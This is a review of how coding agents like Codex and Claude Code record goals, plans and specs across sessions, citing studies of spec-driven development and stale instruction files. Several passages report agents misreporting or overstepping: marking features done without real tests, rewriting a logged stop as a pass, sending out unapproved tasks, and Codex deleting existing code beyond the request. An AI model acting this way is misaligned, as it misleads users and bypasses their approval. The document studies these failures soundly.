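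Codex must keep four sections up to date. "Progress" is a checklist with timestamps. When Codex stops in the middle of a task, it splits the entry into what it has finished and what remains, so the next session doesn't mistake a partly finished feature for a complete one. "Surprises & Discoveries" holds unexpected bugs and other findings that affected the approach, each with a short piece of evidence such as test output. Without it, a later session might retry something that has already failed. The "Decision Log" lists each decision with its reason, date and author. At the end of a major stage, Codex uses "Outcomes & Retrospective" to compare the result with the original purpose.

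OpenAI requires Codex to record any change of course in the plan's log, update every other section to match, and add a note at the bottom explaining the reason. The plan is therefore both a current specification and a record of changes. These rules also cover retiring the old version, which an ordinary instruction file leaves to whoever edits it.

PLANS.md also instructs Codex not to ask the user for next steps and to "resolve ambiguities autonomously". These instructions make sense for a run that continues while the user sleeps, and OpenAI reports that Codex, using a very similar file, worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt. But they also mean the agent makes many of the decisions in the log without the user.

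### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes two failures that compaction didn't prevent. Agents building a large web app over several sessions often tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

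Anthropic gave the first session a different prompt from all the others. The agent in that session, called the *initializer agent*, expands the user's request into a feature list, writes a script that starts the app, creates a progress file and makes the first entry in the project's version history. When Anthropic asked for a clone of its own chat website, claude.ai, the list had over 200 features. Each feature on the list has a description, steps for testing it and a "passes" field that starts as false.

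Every later session starts with the same routine, according to *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's post by the software company ZenML. The agent reads the progress file and the version history, picks the most important unfinished feature and starts the app. Before adding anything, it checks that the basics still work. To do this in the chat clone, the agent opened a chat, sent a message and waited for a reply. After finishing a feature, it commits the code and writes a summary in the progress file.

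According to JR Academy, a technology school, the later agents may write freely in the progress file but may change only the "passes" field in the feature list. In its prompt, Anthropic calls it "unacceptable" to delete or change tests because the app could then have missing or broken features. For example, an agent that couldn't get file uploads to work might otherwise complete the list by deleting their entry.

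The lock is only an instruction, so an agent can still break it. According to a passage quoted in *Harness engineering guide*, Anthropic chose JSON, a format with named fields, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown file. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by two Anthropic employees, notes that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A hook could prevent them by rejecting any edit to the list that changes anything other than "passes".

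Even when the list states the right goal, the one field that agents may change can be wrong. Claude tended to mark features as complete after a few technical checks, without trying them the way a user would. ZenML reports that giving it a browser to click through the app helped a lot, but the agent couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that used them stayed buggier.

### The invoicing revision in both designs

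Suppose the invoicing program from the first section has an execution plan. On Monday, the plan's decision log and data types specify decimals, and an acceptance test expects a $19.99 invoice to be stored as 19.99. On Wednesday, the user asks for whole cents. If Codex follows PLANS.md, it logs the decision and the reason, changes the data types, and corrects the expected result to 1999. If it overlooks the acceptance test, the correct code will fail that test in a later session, and Codex may change the code back to decimals.

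On Friday the user gives Codex a new task, adding refunds. AGENTS.md is loaded automatically, but Codex has to open the invoicing plan itself. If it writes a new plan for refunds, OpenAI's rules require that plan to refer to the old one if the old one is in the repository, and otherwise to include everything relevant from it. But if refunds seem too simple to need a plan, Codex may never look at the old one. A decision that affects the whole program should therefore go into AGENTS.md as well.

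With Anthropic's feature list, a lot depends on how the initializer worded the entry on Monday. Suppose it wrote "a $19.99 invoice is stored as 19.99", and a session on Tuesday marked this as passing. When the agent converts the code to whole cents on Wednesday, the entry becomes wrong, but the agent isn't allowed to correct its wording. If it leaves "passes" as true, the mistake does no harm until someone runs the test again. If it changes the field to false, Friday's agent may treat the entry as unfinished work and convert the invoices back. A line about whole cents in the progress file would give Friday's agent the newer decision, but the agent would still have no rule for which file takes precedence.

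The user can fix this by editing the list by hand or by letting the agent change that one entry, but has to know that the entry exists among perhaps 200 others. Anthropic designed the set-up around a single request at the start, so it has no separate place to record a later change of mind.

The initializer could avoid this problem by writing "the customer's copy of a $19.99 invoice shows $19.99", which is true before and after the revision. Most of the examples Anthropic published are of this kind, such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation". Goals that describe what a user can see need fewer corrections, so locking them causes fewer problems. However, the list then omits the cents rule, and Friday's agent has to learn it from the progress file or the code.

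### Who may change the recorded goal

An agent that can edit its plan to follow a user's revision can also edit it to match its own departure from what the user wanted. Suppose Codex works alone on Thursday and finds that a payment library expects decimal amounts. It could convert amounts only when it calls the library, but it switches the whole program back to decimals, against the user's wishes. It then follows PLANS.md fully, logging the decision with a good reason and updating every section. On Friday a new session gets a consistent plan for a program that stores decimals. The thorough updates make the departure harder to notice because they removed most of the text that reflected the user's wishes.

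The decision log would still contain Wednesday's entry, and the author field might show that the user made that decision and Codex made the later one. But "author" could also mean whoever wrote the entry, in which case Codex is the author of both. Even if the log correctly identifies who made each decision, OpenAI gives no rule that a user's decision outranks the agent's. It would help to quote the user's words in the log and to let the agent propose changes to those entries but not make them.

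The same departure would be easier to catch in the locked list. If the user had updated the entry to whole cents on Wednesday, the entry would still be there on Friday and its test would fail. The agent could hide the failure only by falsely marking the feature as passing.

However, an agent wrote most of what Anthropic's design locks in. The user asked for a clone of a website, and the agent expanded that request into more than 200 requirements. Any misunderstanding in that first session becomes part of the goal for every later session. In the talk that AI Engineer summarizes, Andrew Wilson of Anthropic said that the initializer's long lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. OpenAI suggests that users check an execution plan before the long run begins, and that check is even more important when the list is locked.

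### What the makers have changed since

OpenAI's *Best practices* now recommends Plan mode for most people and reserves execution plans in PLANS.md for longer or more advanced work. In Plan mode, Codex gathers information and asks clarifying questions before it starts building. This gives the user a say in ambiguities that the agent would otherwise settle alone, at least those it notices at the start. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as easier to steer in the middle of a run, which helps users make later changes, but the agent still has to write those changes down for the next session.

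An OpenAI team that had Codex write all of its code also reported problems with keeping everything in one large AGENTS.md. The team called the file "a graveyard of stale rules" in which agents couldn't tell what was still true, according to passages quoted in *Harness engineering guide*. It cut the file to roughly 100 lines that point to other documents, including execution plans, which it keeps under version control with the code.

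Anthropic has changed its design more. In March 2026, it described a version with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a spec, a builder writes the program, and an evaluator uses the finished app and reports what's wrong. The planner describes the product and the broad technical design but leaves out detailed technical choices, because a mistake in those would spread through everything built on them. At first, before each stage of the work, the builder and the evaluator also agreed in writing on what would count as done. Anthropic dropped the stages once a newer model, Opus 4.6, could build for over two hours without them.

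The spec stays fixed in this version. According to AI Engineer, the harness regularly puts the original text back into the builder's and evaluator's sessions, and the planner doesn't keep rewriting it. The goal is broader than before, and a separate agent now judges whether the work meets it. When the builder made a music program, for example, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the spec called for it. The evaluator needed some tuning, because early versions found real problems and then rationalized approving the work anyway.

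The ban on editing tests has outlasted these changes. Anthropic included it in its prompting guide in October 2025, and *Prompting best practices* still had the same wording in November 2026. The ban may hinder revisions more now that Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) suggests using a detailed test suite as a spec instead of a simple text file. If the invoicing program's spec is a set of tests, one of them expects 19.99, and Wednesday's revision can't succeed unless someone changes that test. The user should say that the request covers the tests too.

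### Comparisons with and without the files

Neither company's account includes a controlled comparison of the same agent doing the same tasks with and without the files. OpenAI reports the length of a run. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026) calls the planning files more important than the model, citing a four-file variant that ran for 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code. But an agent that has drifted from its goal can also run that long and write that much code, so these figures don't show that the work was correct. ZenML points out that Anthropic's post on the feature list has no completion rates, bug counts or baseline.

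The closest thing to a comparison is a demonstration from March 2026. Anthropic asked a single agent to build a program for making retro video games, and gave the same task to the planner, builder and evaluator together. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The other version was playable but had some flaws. It took about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent's attempt. The demonstration can't show how much the written spec contributed, because each setup ran only once and the second also had an evaluator and a much larger budget.

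Anthropic also tried leaving out the planner. The builder then started without writing a spec and produced a program with fewer features. This comes closer to isolating the effect of a written goal, but Anthropic reports no numbers, and the planner had instructions to be ambitious, so we would expect it to list more features. Extra features also aren't always what the user wanted. For the game maker, the planner added sound, animation and AI tools that weren't in the one-sentence request.

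These demonstrations are some evidence that written goals help an agent complete a large job. But the goal never changed, as in the experiments with instruction files, so they don't test whether a revised goal would persist into the next session under either design.

### 283 sessions with codified context

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) gives a longer record of ordinary use. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, built a multiplayer game with Claude Code over 70 days of part-time work. The project took 283 sessions and 2,801 prompts and grew to about 108,000 lines of code. Claude Code wrote all of the code, and Vasilopoulos kept the information the agent needed in a large set of files.

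| Part | Size | When an agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| General rules, or "constitution" | 1 file, about 660 lines | At the start of every session |
| Instructions for specialist agents | 19 files, about 9,300 lines | When a task calls for that specialist |
| Documents on parts of the game | 34 files, about 16,250 lines | When an agent searches for them |

Together they total about 26,200 lines, or 24 percent of the size of the code, though this includes a 1,600-line search program. They started as a single file of about 100 lines. Vasilopoulos added most of the rest after something went wrong or after explaining the same thing repeatedly.

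These files are closer to a technical manual than to a plan. They mainly describe how the game works, so when a document and the code disagree, the document is usually out of date. If a document stated a goal instead, the code could just as well be what's out of date. The agent wrote and updated the documents at Vasilopoulos's direction, typically with one or two prompts in the session that changed the code. This is a compromise between OpenAI's design and Anthropic's, since the agent does the editing and a person decides when it's needed. Maintaining the files took one to two hours a week, including regular reviews of all of them.

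The most-used document covered how the game saves players' progress. It came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs related to saving in that time. He doesn't claim that the document prevented such bugs, and there was no similar project without it to show how many would have occurred otherwise.

The main failure was outdated documents. On at least two occasions, agents wrote code that conflicted with recent changes because a document still described the old version. In one case, a document on combat referred to character statistics that the project had replaced, and the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error. Vasilopoulos caught both problems within the same session. An error that no test covered could have lasted longer, so two is probably a minimum.

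Overlap between the files adds to this risk, because a change may need to be made in two places. Over half the text in the specialists' instructions is knowledge about the game, and some of it deliberately repeats the other documents because agents made more mistakes when they had to look everything up.

The paper's sample document may contain a leftover of this kind. After a long hunt for a bug, the project switched from using time to using a count of shots to generate random numbers in combat. The sample has the new formula but still lists synchronized time as a requirement. Time may matter elsewhere in the combat code, but an agent that read only this document could easily conclude that the formula depends on it.

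Vasilopoulos also wrote a script that runs at the start of a session and warns the agent when code has changed but the matching document hasn't. In the invoicing program, it would detect the switch to cents on Wednesday if the agent hadn't updated the documentation. It would miss a decision that the user had made but the agent hadn't yet implemented, because no code would have changed. It would also miss Thursday's return to decimals if the agent updated the code and the document together.

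## Spec-driven development: what 73,000 public repositories and 21 practitioners show

Vasilopoulos had to work out his own routine for keeping documents current. Several tools now supply such a routine under the name spec-driven development, in which a person and an agent agree on a spec before the agent writes any code. Three widely used ones are Fission AI's OpenSpec, GitHub's Spec Kit, and Kiro. According to *OpenSpec*, the reason for such tools is that coding assistants are unpredictable "when requirements live only in chat history".

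Most of the evidence on these tools has come from their makers. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, compared what the makers recommend with what people do. It found that people disagree even about whether to keep a spec up to date.

### How three tools store a changing goal

OpenSpec keeps what people have agreed apart from what they have only proposed. One folder contains the *capability specs*, with one lasting file for each area of the program, such as logins or payments. Another contains the proposed changes, each in a folder of its own. The example in OpenSpec's *Concepts* is a program that logs users out after 30 minutes of inactivity and should do so after 15 instead. The change goes through this cycle:

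1. The user asks for the change. The agent drafts a proposal, a technical design, a task list and a *change spec*, which contains only the requirements that the change adds, modifies or removes. Here it contains the 15-minute limit and a note that the limit used to be 30.
2. The user reads and corrects the drafts, and the agent implements the tasks. It can then compare the code with the drafts, but this check is optional.
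3. OpenSpec merges the change spec into the capability spec for logins, where the 15-minute requirement replaces the 30-minute one.
4. OpenSpec moves the change's folder to an archive and adds the date to its name.

A single archive command performs the merge and the move, so the old requirement is retired as part of the normal routine. With an instruction file, somebody has to remember to delete the old line. But somebody still has to run the archive command, and nothing forces the user to finish a change. OpenSpec's *Core Concepts at a Glance* describes the documents as "enablers, not gates". Until the merge, the code has the 15-minute limit while the capability spec still has the 30-minute one, so an agent that starts a new session and reads only the capability spec gets the old limit. OpenSpec's *Glossary* lists a sync command that can shorten this gap by merging implemented requirements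 without archiving the change.

For the invoicing program, OpenSpec has the same gap as a feature list that describes only what users can see. It advises users to leave anything that could change without affecting visible behavior out of a spec, so Wednesday's switch to whole cents belongs in the change's design document. Archiving merges only the change spec into the capability spec, so the cents decision would end up in the archive and Friday's agent wouldn't find it in the capability spec. The user could add a requirement about something visible, such as "a full refund brings the balance to exactly zero", or put the cents rule in the project's instruction file. If another program reads the stored amounts, their format is visible behavior and belongs in the spec.

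Kiro has one spec for each feature. To change the goal, the user edits the requirements and clicks Refine in the design document, and Kiro updates the design and tasks to match. The earlier wording remains only in version control. Grabowski (*The Spec Growth Engine*, 2026) writes that Kiro's users delete the spec once the feature is complete. Agarwal and colleagues, who read Kiro's documentation in October 2026, instead classify it as a tool that keeps specs current. They also found almost 33,000 Kiro requirements files in public repositories, so many users don't delete them.

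Spec Kit creates a numbered folder for each change request and lets the team decide what to do with it afterward. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* offers three choices: keep each folder as a permanent historical record, maintain the spec and regenerate the other documents from it, or update the documents with discoveries from the code and tasks and then reconcile them all. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Spec Kit's documentation didn't cover this choice until June 2026. If a team never chose, Monday's decimal spec and Wednesday's cents spec could sit side by side. A reader could probably tell from the folder numbers which is newer, but not how much of the older one still applies.

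### Living specs, change records and discarded specs

Of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, ten kept a living spec, six kept a growing record of change specs, and three discarded specs after the work was done. Five of the eight tool makers kept a living spec, while the tool users were more evenly divided.

A living spec is easier for an agent to use than a change record, provided someone maintains it. With only a change record, a reader has to go through the changes in order and work out which ones later changes replaced to find the current goal. OpenSpec combines the two, and Kiro leaves the change record to version control.

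Discarding the spec removes the risk that a later agent will follow an outdated one. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes repositories where six months of agent work has left a pile of requirements, plans and review reports that nobody has updated for weeks, although the code has changed significantly since. But if the spec is discarded, the user's decisions have to be recorded elsewhere. The three practitioners who discarded specs kept a design record in an issue tracker, in the documentation of individual folders or in acceptance tests, all of which can also go out of date.

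An agent can also pick up outdated requirements from an archive. An OpenSpec archive is an ordinary folder in the project, so an agent that searches the files for "log out after" may find last year's 30-minute requirement along with the current one. The date in the folder name should help the agent tell them apart, if it notices the date. The archive grows with every change, while the number of capability specs stays about the same as the number of features in the program. Agarwal and colleagues raise this risk but cite only one Reddit contribution as support, and they didn't measure how often agents act on archived text.

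A record kept only in version control is much less likely to confuse an agent, because an agent's context usually contains only the project's current files. But developers rarely look through old versions either, and renaming files or combining commits can make the record hard to trace. Agarwal and colleagues recommend making living specs easy for agents to reach and keeping the older records for people investigating a past decision. They also note that most archived records describe what changed but not why, since agents drafted them and the user may never have stated a reason.

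### What the repositories contain

Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant to spec-driven development, and interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. They also searched GitHub for spec files and found 470,795 in 73,030 public repositories. They searched separately for Kiro's files, which have different names.

Ninety-two percent of the files in this collection first appeared in 2026, which shows how fast the practice has spread. The collection is a poor sample of serious projects, though. One app generator's account produced 13,749 of the repositories, and only 923 had at least 100 stars, which are roughly bookmarks from other users. For most of their analysis, the researchers kept only repositories that used a known tool and had at least ten stars, ten commits (saved sets of changes) affecting specs, and an open-source license.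 That left 266 repositories with 36,890 files. OpenSpec produced 78 percent of those files, so the results describe OpenSpec more than the other tools.

In this sample, 81.5 percent of spec files have only one recorded commit. The share depends heavily on the kind of file, so the overall figure doesn't by itself show that people write specs and then neglect them.

| Kind of file | One recorded commit | A section or more of implementation detail |
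|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec capability specs | 47% | 75% |
| OpenSpec change specs still open | 84% | 55% |
| OpenSpec archived changes | 95% | 40% |
| Spec Kit specs | 74% | 88% |
| Kiro requirements | 74% | 75% |

Archived changes outnumber capability specs by about three to one (19,067 to 6,644), and nobody is supposed to edit an archived change. The histories that Agarwal and colleagues retrieved also don't follow a file when it moves. OpenSpec moves every completed change to the archive, so a change spec that the user corrected four times before the move can show only one commit. Developers can also combine several edits into one commit before sharing them.

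Even a perfect count of commits wouldn't show whether a spec is out of date. Suppose the invoicing program has two specs with one commit each. The spec for invoice emails is still correct because nobody has changed those emails since Monday. The spec for stored amounts still requires decimals, although the code switched to cents on Wednesday. A spec with five commits might be just as outdated if the later ones only fixed typos. To find outdated specs, someone would have to check whether the behavior changed while the spec didn't.

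In a broader set of repositories, a more encouraging 81 percent of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that edited a spec also edited code. But this figure has a similar weakness, because the researchers collected only pull requests that edited a spec. They would have missed any that changed the code without updating the spec.

The figure on implementation detail is better evidence of a future problem. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 of the documents. From its answers, they estimate that 77.6 percent of specs describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three quarters of those name details such as functions, file paths or library versions, which can change whenever someone reorganizes the code, even if the user's goal stays the same. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to keep this material out of the spec, yet it takes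 up a section or more in 75 percent of the OpenSpec files meant to last. Users told the interviewers that they include it because agents do better with it, especially on complex tasks. They may well be right, but none of them mentioned that it makes the spec go out of date sooner.

Almost all spec files (98.3 percent) have a single author, and in 63 percent of the repositories only one person has ever edited a spec. Bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments on specific lines of specs. These records don't show who read a spec or discussed it elsewhere. In the interviews, seven practitioners said they read every spec in full, seven read them partially, and five left most of the reviewing to agents. Since agents also draft nearly all the specs, an agent that misunderstands a revision may write its mistake into the spec, where it could remain unnoticed.

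### When the spec and the code disagree

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two reasons code may not match its spec. In their example, the spec requires the program to log users out after 30 minutes, but the code waits 60. In *implementation drift*, the user wants 30 minutes, but the agent built 60. In *spec decay*, the user later changed the limit to 60 and the agent updated the code, but nobody updated the spec.

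In implementation drift, the spec is correct but the agent didn't follow it, so someone should change the code back to 30. In spec decay, the spec is out of date, so someone should change it to 60. Comparing the spec with the code reveals the same mismatch in both cases, so choosing the right repair requires knowing what the user last agreed to. An agent that always trusts the spec would fix implementation drift, but in spec decay it would undo the user's decision. Agents do often follow an outdated instruction file over the code.

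If the archive contains an approved change from 30 minutes to 60, the spec is what needs fixing. This is a good reason to keep old change records somewhere, even if agents shouldn't read them routinely.

The revisions that cause spec decay may never reach the archive. Most practitioners use spec-driven development selectively and skip it for small tasks and bugs. The researchers estimate that 82 percent of specs describe new features. One practitioner said of urgent fixes that "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". According to OpenSpec, its own process may not be worthwhile for a trivial one-line fix. Changing a limit from 30 to 60 can be such a fix, yet it alters what the user has agreed to. Another practitioner warned that a small change may affect ten other features.

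Eight of the practitioners described implementation drift and seven described spec decay, including one who described both. Both problems are therefore familiar, though these counts don't measure how often either happens. Reddit users who saw implementation drift tended to blame their own instructions or the model, and added more conventions to their instruction files. Practitioners who saw spec decay blamed incomplete or unlinked specs, so they limited what specs covered or linked them together. A wrong diagnosis would waste this effort, since clearer instructions to follow an outdated spec make things worse.

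The tools' own checks mostly address implementation drift. OpenSpec's verify command, for instance, compares the code with the current change before archiving. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't determine whether any tool checks that an older spec still matches the code months later. Some practitioners had built such checks themselves, using either scheduled agent reviews or tests that run on every change. These checks were costly, and the agent reviews were unreliable. One verify command worked only about half the time.

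Tests are more dependable but cover only the behavior that someone thought to test. If the same agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three, leaving no mismatch to reveal it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that tools detect code changes that affect a spec, draft an update from the user's prompts and the changed code, and ask a person to confirm it. The prompts matter most in this proposal because they may be the only evidence that the user asked for 60.

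### Benefits and costs

Eighteen of the 21 practitioners said specs made agents' work more reliable. Users reported less debugging and rework, and larger tasks that needed less supervision. Tool makers spoke more about memory. One said that with a spec the agent doesn't start "from zero every time".

These reports come from people who had chosen the practice and volunteered to talk about it, while the models were also improving. One of them attributed the gains largely to "models becoming so much better", and another thought direct prompting worked better than detailed plans. People discussing specs on Reddit were even more skeptical. A team that had used specs for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's account, but it does compare specs with direct prompting. Runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as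 long.

Fourteen practitioners complained about token or model costs, and one reported that making the plan consumed 80 percent of the tokens. Others said they recovered some of the cost later through less rework. Several users found long agent-written specs tiring to read, while some tool makers said that reviewing a short spec spared them from reviewing code. In a few organizations, specs helped developers and other staff understand each other. A product owner told one practitioner, "Now I see what my developers are doing". Teams with only developers saw less of this benefit.

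Agarwal and colleagues offer another explanation, that the gains may come from the user having to state the goal before the agent starts. Agents ask questions while drafting a spec, and reading the draft shows users what they haven't decided yet. If this explanation is right, any form of planning beforehand should help about as much, including the plan modes already built into coding agents.

If most of a spec's benefit comes from thinking the goal through, users would get it on the day they write the spec, even if no agent ever opened the file again. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that specs carry changes in the goal into later sessions. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing where the benefit comes from by giving agents the same tasks under three conditions: with a spec the user has written, with that spec withheld, and with no spec written at all. A version in which the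 goal changes between sessions would be even more useful here.

### A workflow with approval at every stage

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) followed a stricter process through nine pieces of work in seven projects, including scientific software, books and their own paper. They had designed the process for Claude Code and were its only users. Work goes from a decision record to a spec, a plan and a task list, and the user approves each document before the next stage. A separate agent reviews the documents. The main agent then assigns tasks one at a time to helper agents, which may change only the files listed in their task.

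After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with a list it made at the start. If it finds a change that no task declared, it should stop and record the problem. Except for a read-only restriction on the reviewer, these controls are instructions, so they work only if the main agent follows them.

The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from cloud-sync software, three from changes Abdo and Brom had requested or authorized during the run, one from a test command and one from a helper agent. The check stopped the work in only four cases, three of them because of the sync software. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the main agent had recorded as clean, so 11 is an undercount.

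None of the three cases involving the authors' requests led to a real stop. In two, the main agent recorded a deviation and continued. In the third, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the main agent still went on to the next block within minutes.

The process had no set way to handle a user who changed their mind during a run. For an agent that has to follow a changing goal, this gap seems more serious than the stray files. Some runs used improvised, numbered amendments to the task list, which Abdo and Brom approved, but direct requests bypassed these, so a revision could change the work without changing the approved documents. They suggest a formal amendment, approved by the user and included in the later checks, but didn't test it.

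A written amendment can also be wrong about what people want. While revising a book, the main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The book's authors gave an ambiguous reply about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The main agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and sent them out without asking. The authors later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

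The documents did help with interruptions. One book revision continued through eight rounds over 15 days, and a video-analysis feature through nine rounds over six days. In three projects, a session ran out of context, and work resumed from an automatic summary, the task checkboxes and the log. The authors had also approved a warning about the synchronization software for the project's memory, and it appeared in the decision record for the next feature.

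The study had no comparison without the controls, so it doesn't show what they prevented. Claude Code also did much of the analysis, using logs it had written itself. The successful restarts are still decent evidence that written progress can carry over to a new session. The failures suggest that whatever enforces an approved document should be outside the agent's control.

### Blocking a merge when spec and code diverge

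Grabowski proposes such a control in the Spec Growth Engine. Each major part of a program has a spec listing what it must provide to other parts, which files belong to it and which other parts it may use. Ordinary software, with no language model, compares these specs with the code. If they differ on certain points, the software blocks the merge, the step that adds new code to the shared version of the project.

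The errors that block a merge are structural, such as a file that belongs to no spec or code that uses another part of the program without declaring it. Behavior without test evidence only triggers a warning. The engine could therefore block a login module that started using the payment module without declaring it, but a change from 30 minutes to 60 would pass, because it alters neither the files nor the connections between them. Grabowski says the result makes drift "a structural impossibility", but this is true at most for drift in the program's structure.

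*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a stricter version. A part counts as verified only if the engine has recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria, and later changes invalidate that evidence. If a test requires a logout after 30 minutes, it would catch the 60-minute code. An agent could still change the test to 60 and leave the spec's wording at 30. Without a language model, the engine has no evident way to detect that mismatch.

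The engine also compares each edited spec with the last version it accepted. If the 30-minute limit is a rule that other parts of the program rely on, the user must approve any change to its wording before the part it belongs to, or any part that depends on it, can count as verified. If the limit appears only among the acceptance criteria, the engine accepts the edit automatically once its other checks pass and shows the user the difference afterward. A user who wants a say before an agent changes a goal therefore has to state that goal as a rule other parts rely on, not only as an acceptance criterion.

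Temporary exceptions get an owner and an expiry date. After that date, the exception blocks further work until someone renews or resolves it, so unlike most records, it can't stay in force after people forget about it. An expiry date works for exceptions because someone can set it in advance, whereas nobody knew on Monday that the decimal rule would last only until Wednesday.

The engine also has an unsupervised mode, in which a second model answers most of the questions that would otherwise go to the user. The user can reverse the second model's decisions after the run, but by then the agent may have written more code that depends on them.

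The proposal includes a worked example, in which a shop adds discount codes to its checkout, but no measurements. Grabowski developed and tested the implementation in agent runs on small, concrete tasks. These short runs show that software can perform the checks, but they give little indication of how much spec decay the engine would prevent, because that decay builds up over months of small revisions.

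## Outdated instruction files: an experiment with 40 projects

Agents may never open an old spec, but they load CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in every session, so an outdated line there can affect every task until someone removes it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what two agents do when such a line contradicts the code. Both usually followed the line, but adding one sentence made them follow the code instead. That sentence helps when the file is out of date, but if a user has changed the file and not yet the code, it would lead the agent to follow the decision the user has just dropped.

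### How often instruction files go out of date

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 repositories from 27 companies and found AI configuration files in 217 of them. Developers had committed 73.8 percent of these files once and never modified them. The files included tool settings, agent definitions and reusable commands as well as instruction files. The study covered about 14 months, so some files were too new to need an edit, and an unedited file, like an unedited spec, can still be correct.

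Counts from public repositories are lower. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 percent of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same for 58 percent of 6,145 configuration files, though their median age was only four months. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), 24 of about 100 files had a single commit, although work on all 24 projects continued afterwards.

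In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for outdated instruction files by comparing them with the code, using an existing checker for README files. The checker collects the names of functions, files and other code elements from the instruction file, then looks for any that were in the code when the file was first committed but are gone now. It found at least one such name in 23.0 percent of 356 public repositories.

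That figure overstates the problem in some ways and understates it in others. The checker flagged only 230 of 18,048 references (1.3 percent) as outdated, and the typical affected repository had just one. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were actually outdated and the rest were false positives or unclear. However, the checker ignores references added in later edits. Treude and Baltes call the result a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise rate. The checker also can't detect outdated conventions. Monday's line about decimal numbers doesn't name anything in the invoicing code, so it would pass the check even a year after the switch to cents.

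In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked the file and folder paths in 3,602 instruction files and estimate that 2.2 percent of the paths were wrong. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61 percent of the paths that code changes had made outdated, usually in the same commit as the change. The uncorrected paths had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Paths are probably easier to maintain than conventions, because an agent that can't find a folder fails visibly.

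Xu and Wu add some examples with dates from large, active projects. For 13 days after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file of agent instructions still described the dashboard as using React 18 and told agents to skip React 19 patterns. In the repository of Codex itself, an instruction in an AGENTS.md file to update a document that no longer existed went uncorrected for 24 days. These cases show that well-maintained projects have the problem too. They are weak evidence of how long errors usually last, because Xu and Wu picked them and maintainers had already found and corrected each one.

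### What the two agents did

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To build the feature, the agent had to make four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as reporting progress with print or with Python's logging system. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file required the other. The request described only what the feature should do.

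The choices came from 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file required print and the code used logging, and in others it was the reverse. An agent that simply preferred logging would therefore match the file about half the time.

Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex used GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice without changes and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The added sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

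| Agent | Choices matching the file, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, with the sentence | Runs passing all tests, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.4% | 7.5% | 94.4% | 100%, 100% |
| Codex | 93.9% | 0.8% | 88.3% | 78.8%, 100% |
| Both | 90.1% | 4.2% | 91.4% | 89.4%, 100% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply it listed the existing modules that used logging and other conventions, and described them as going against CLAUDE.md. So it had seen the difference but treated the code as wrong. A user who read the reply would at least learn about the conflict.

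Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a set of named columns with plain text values, as AGENTS.md required, and the original tests could no longer find the columns. With the sentence, Codex rewrote nothing and reported conflicts in all 80 runs.

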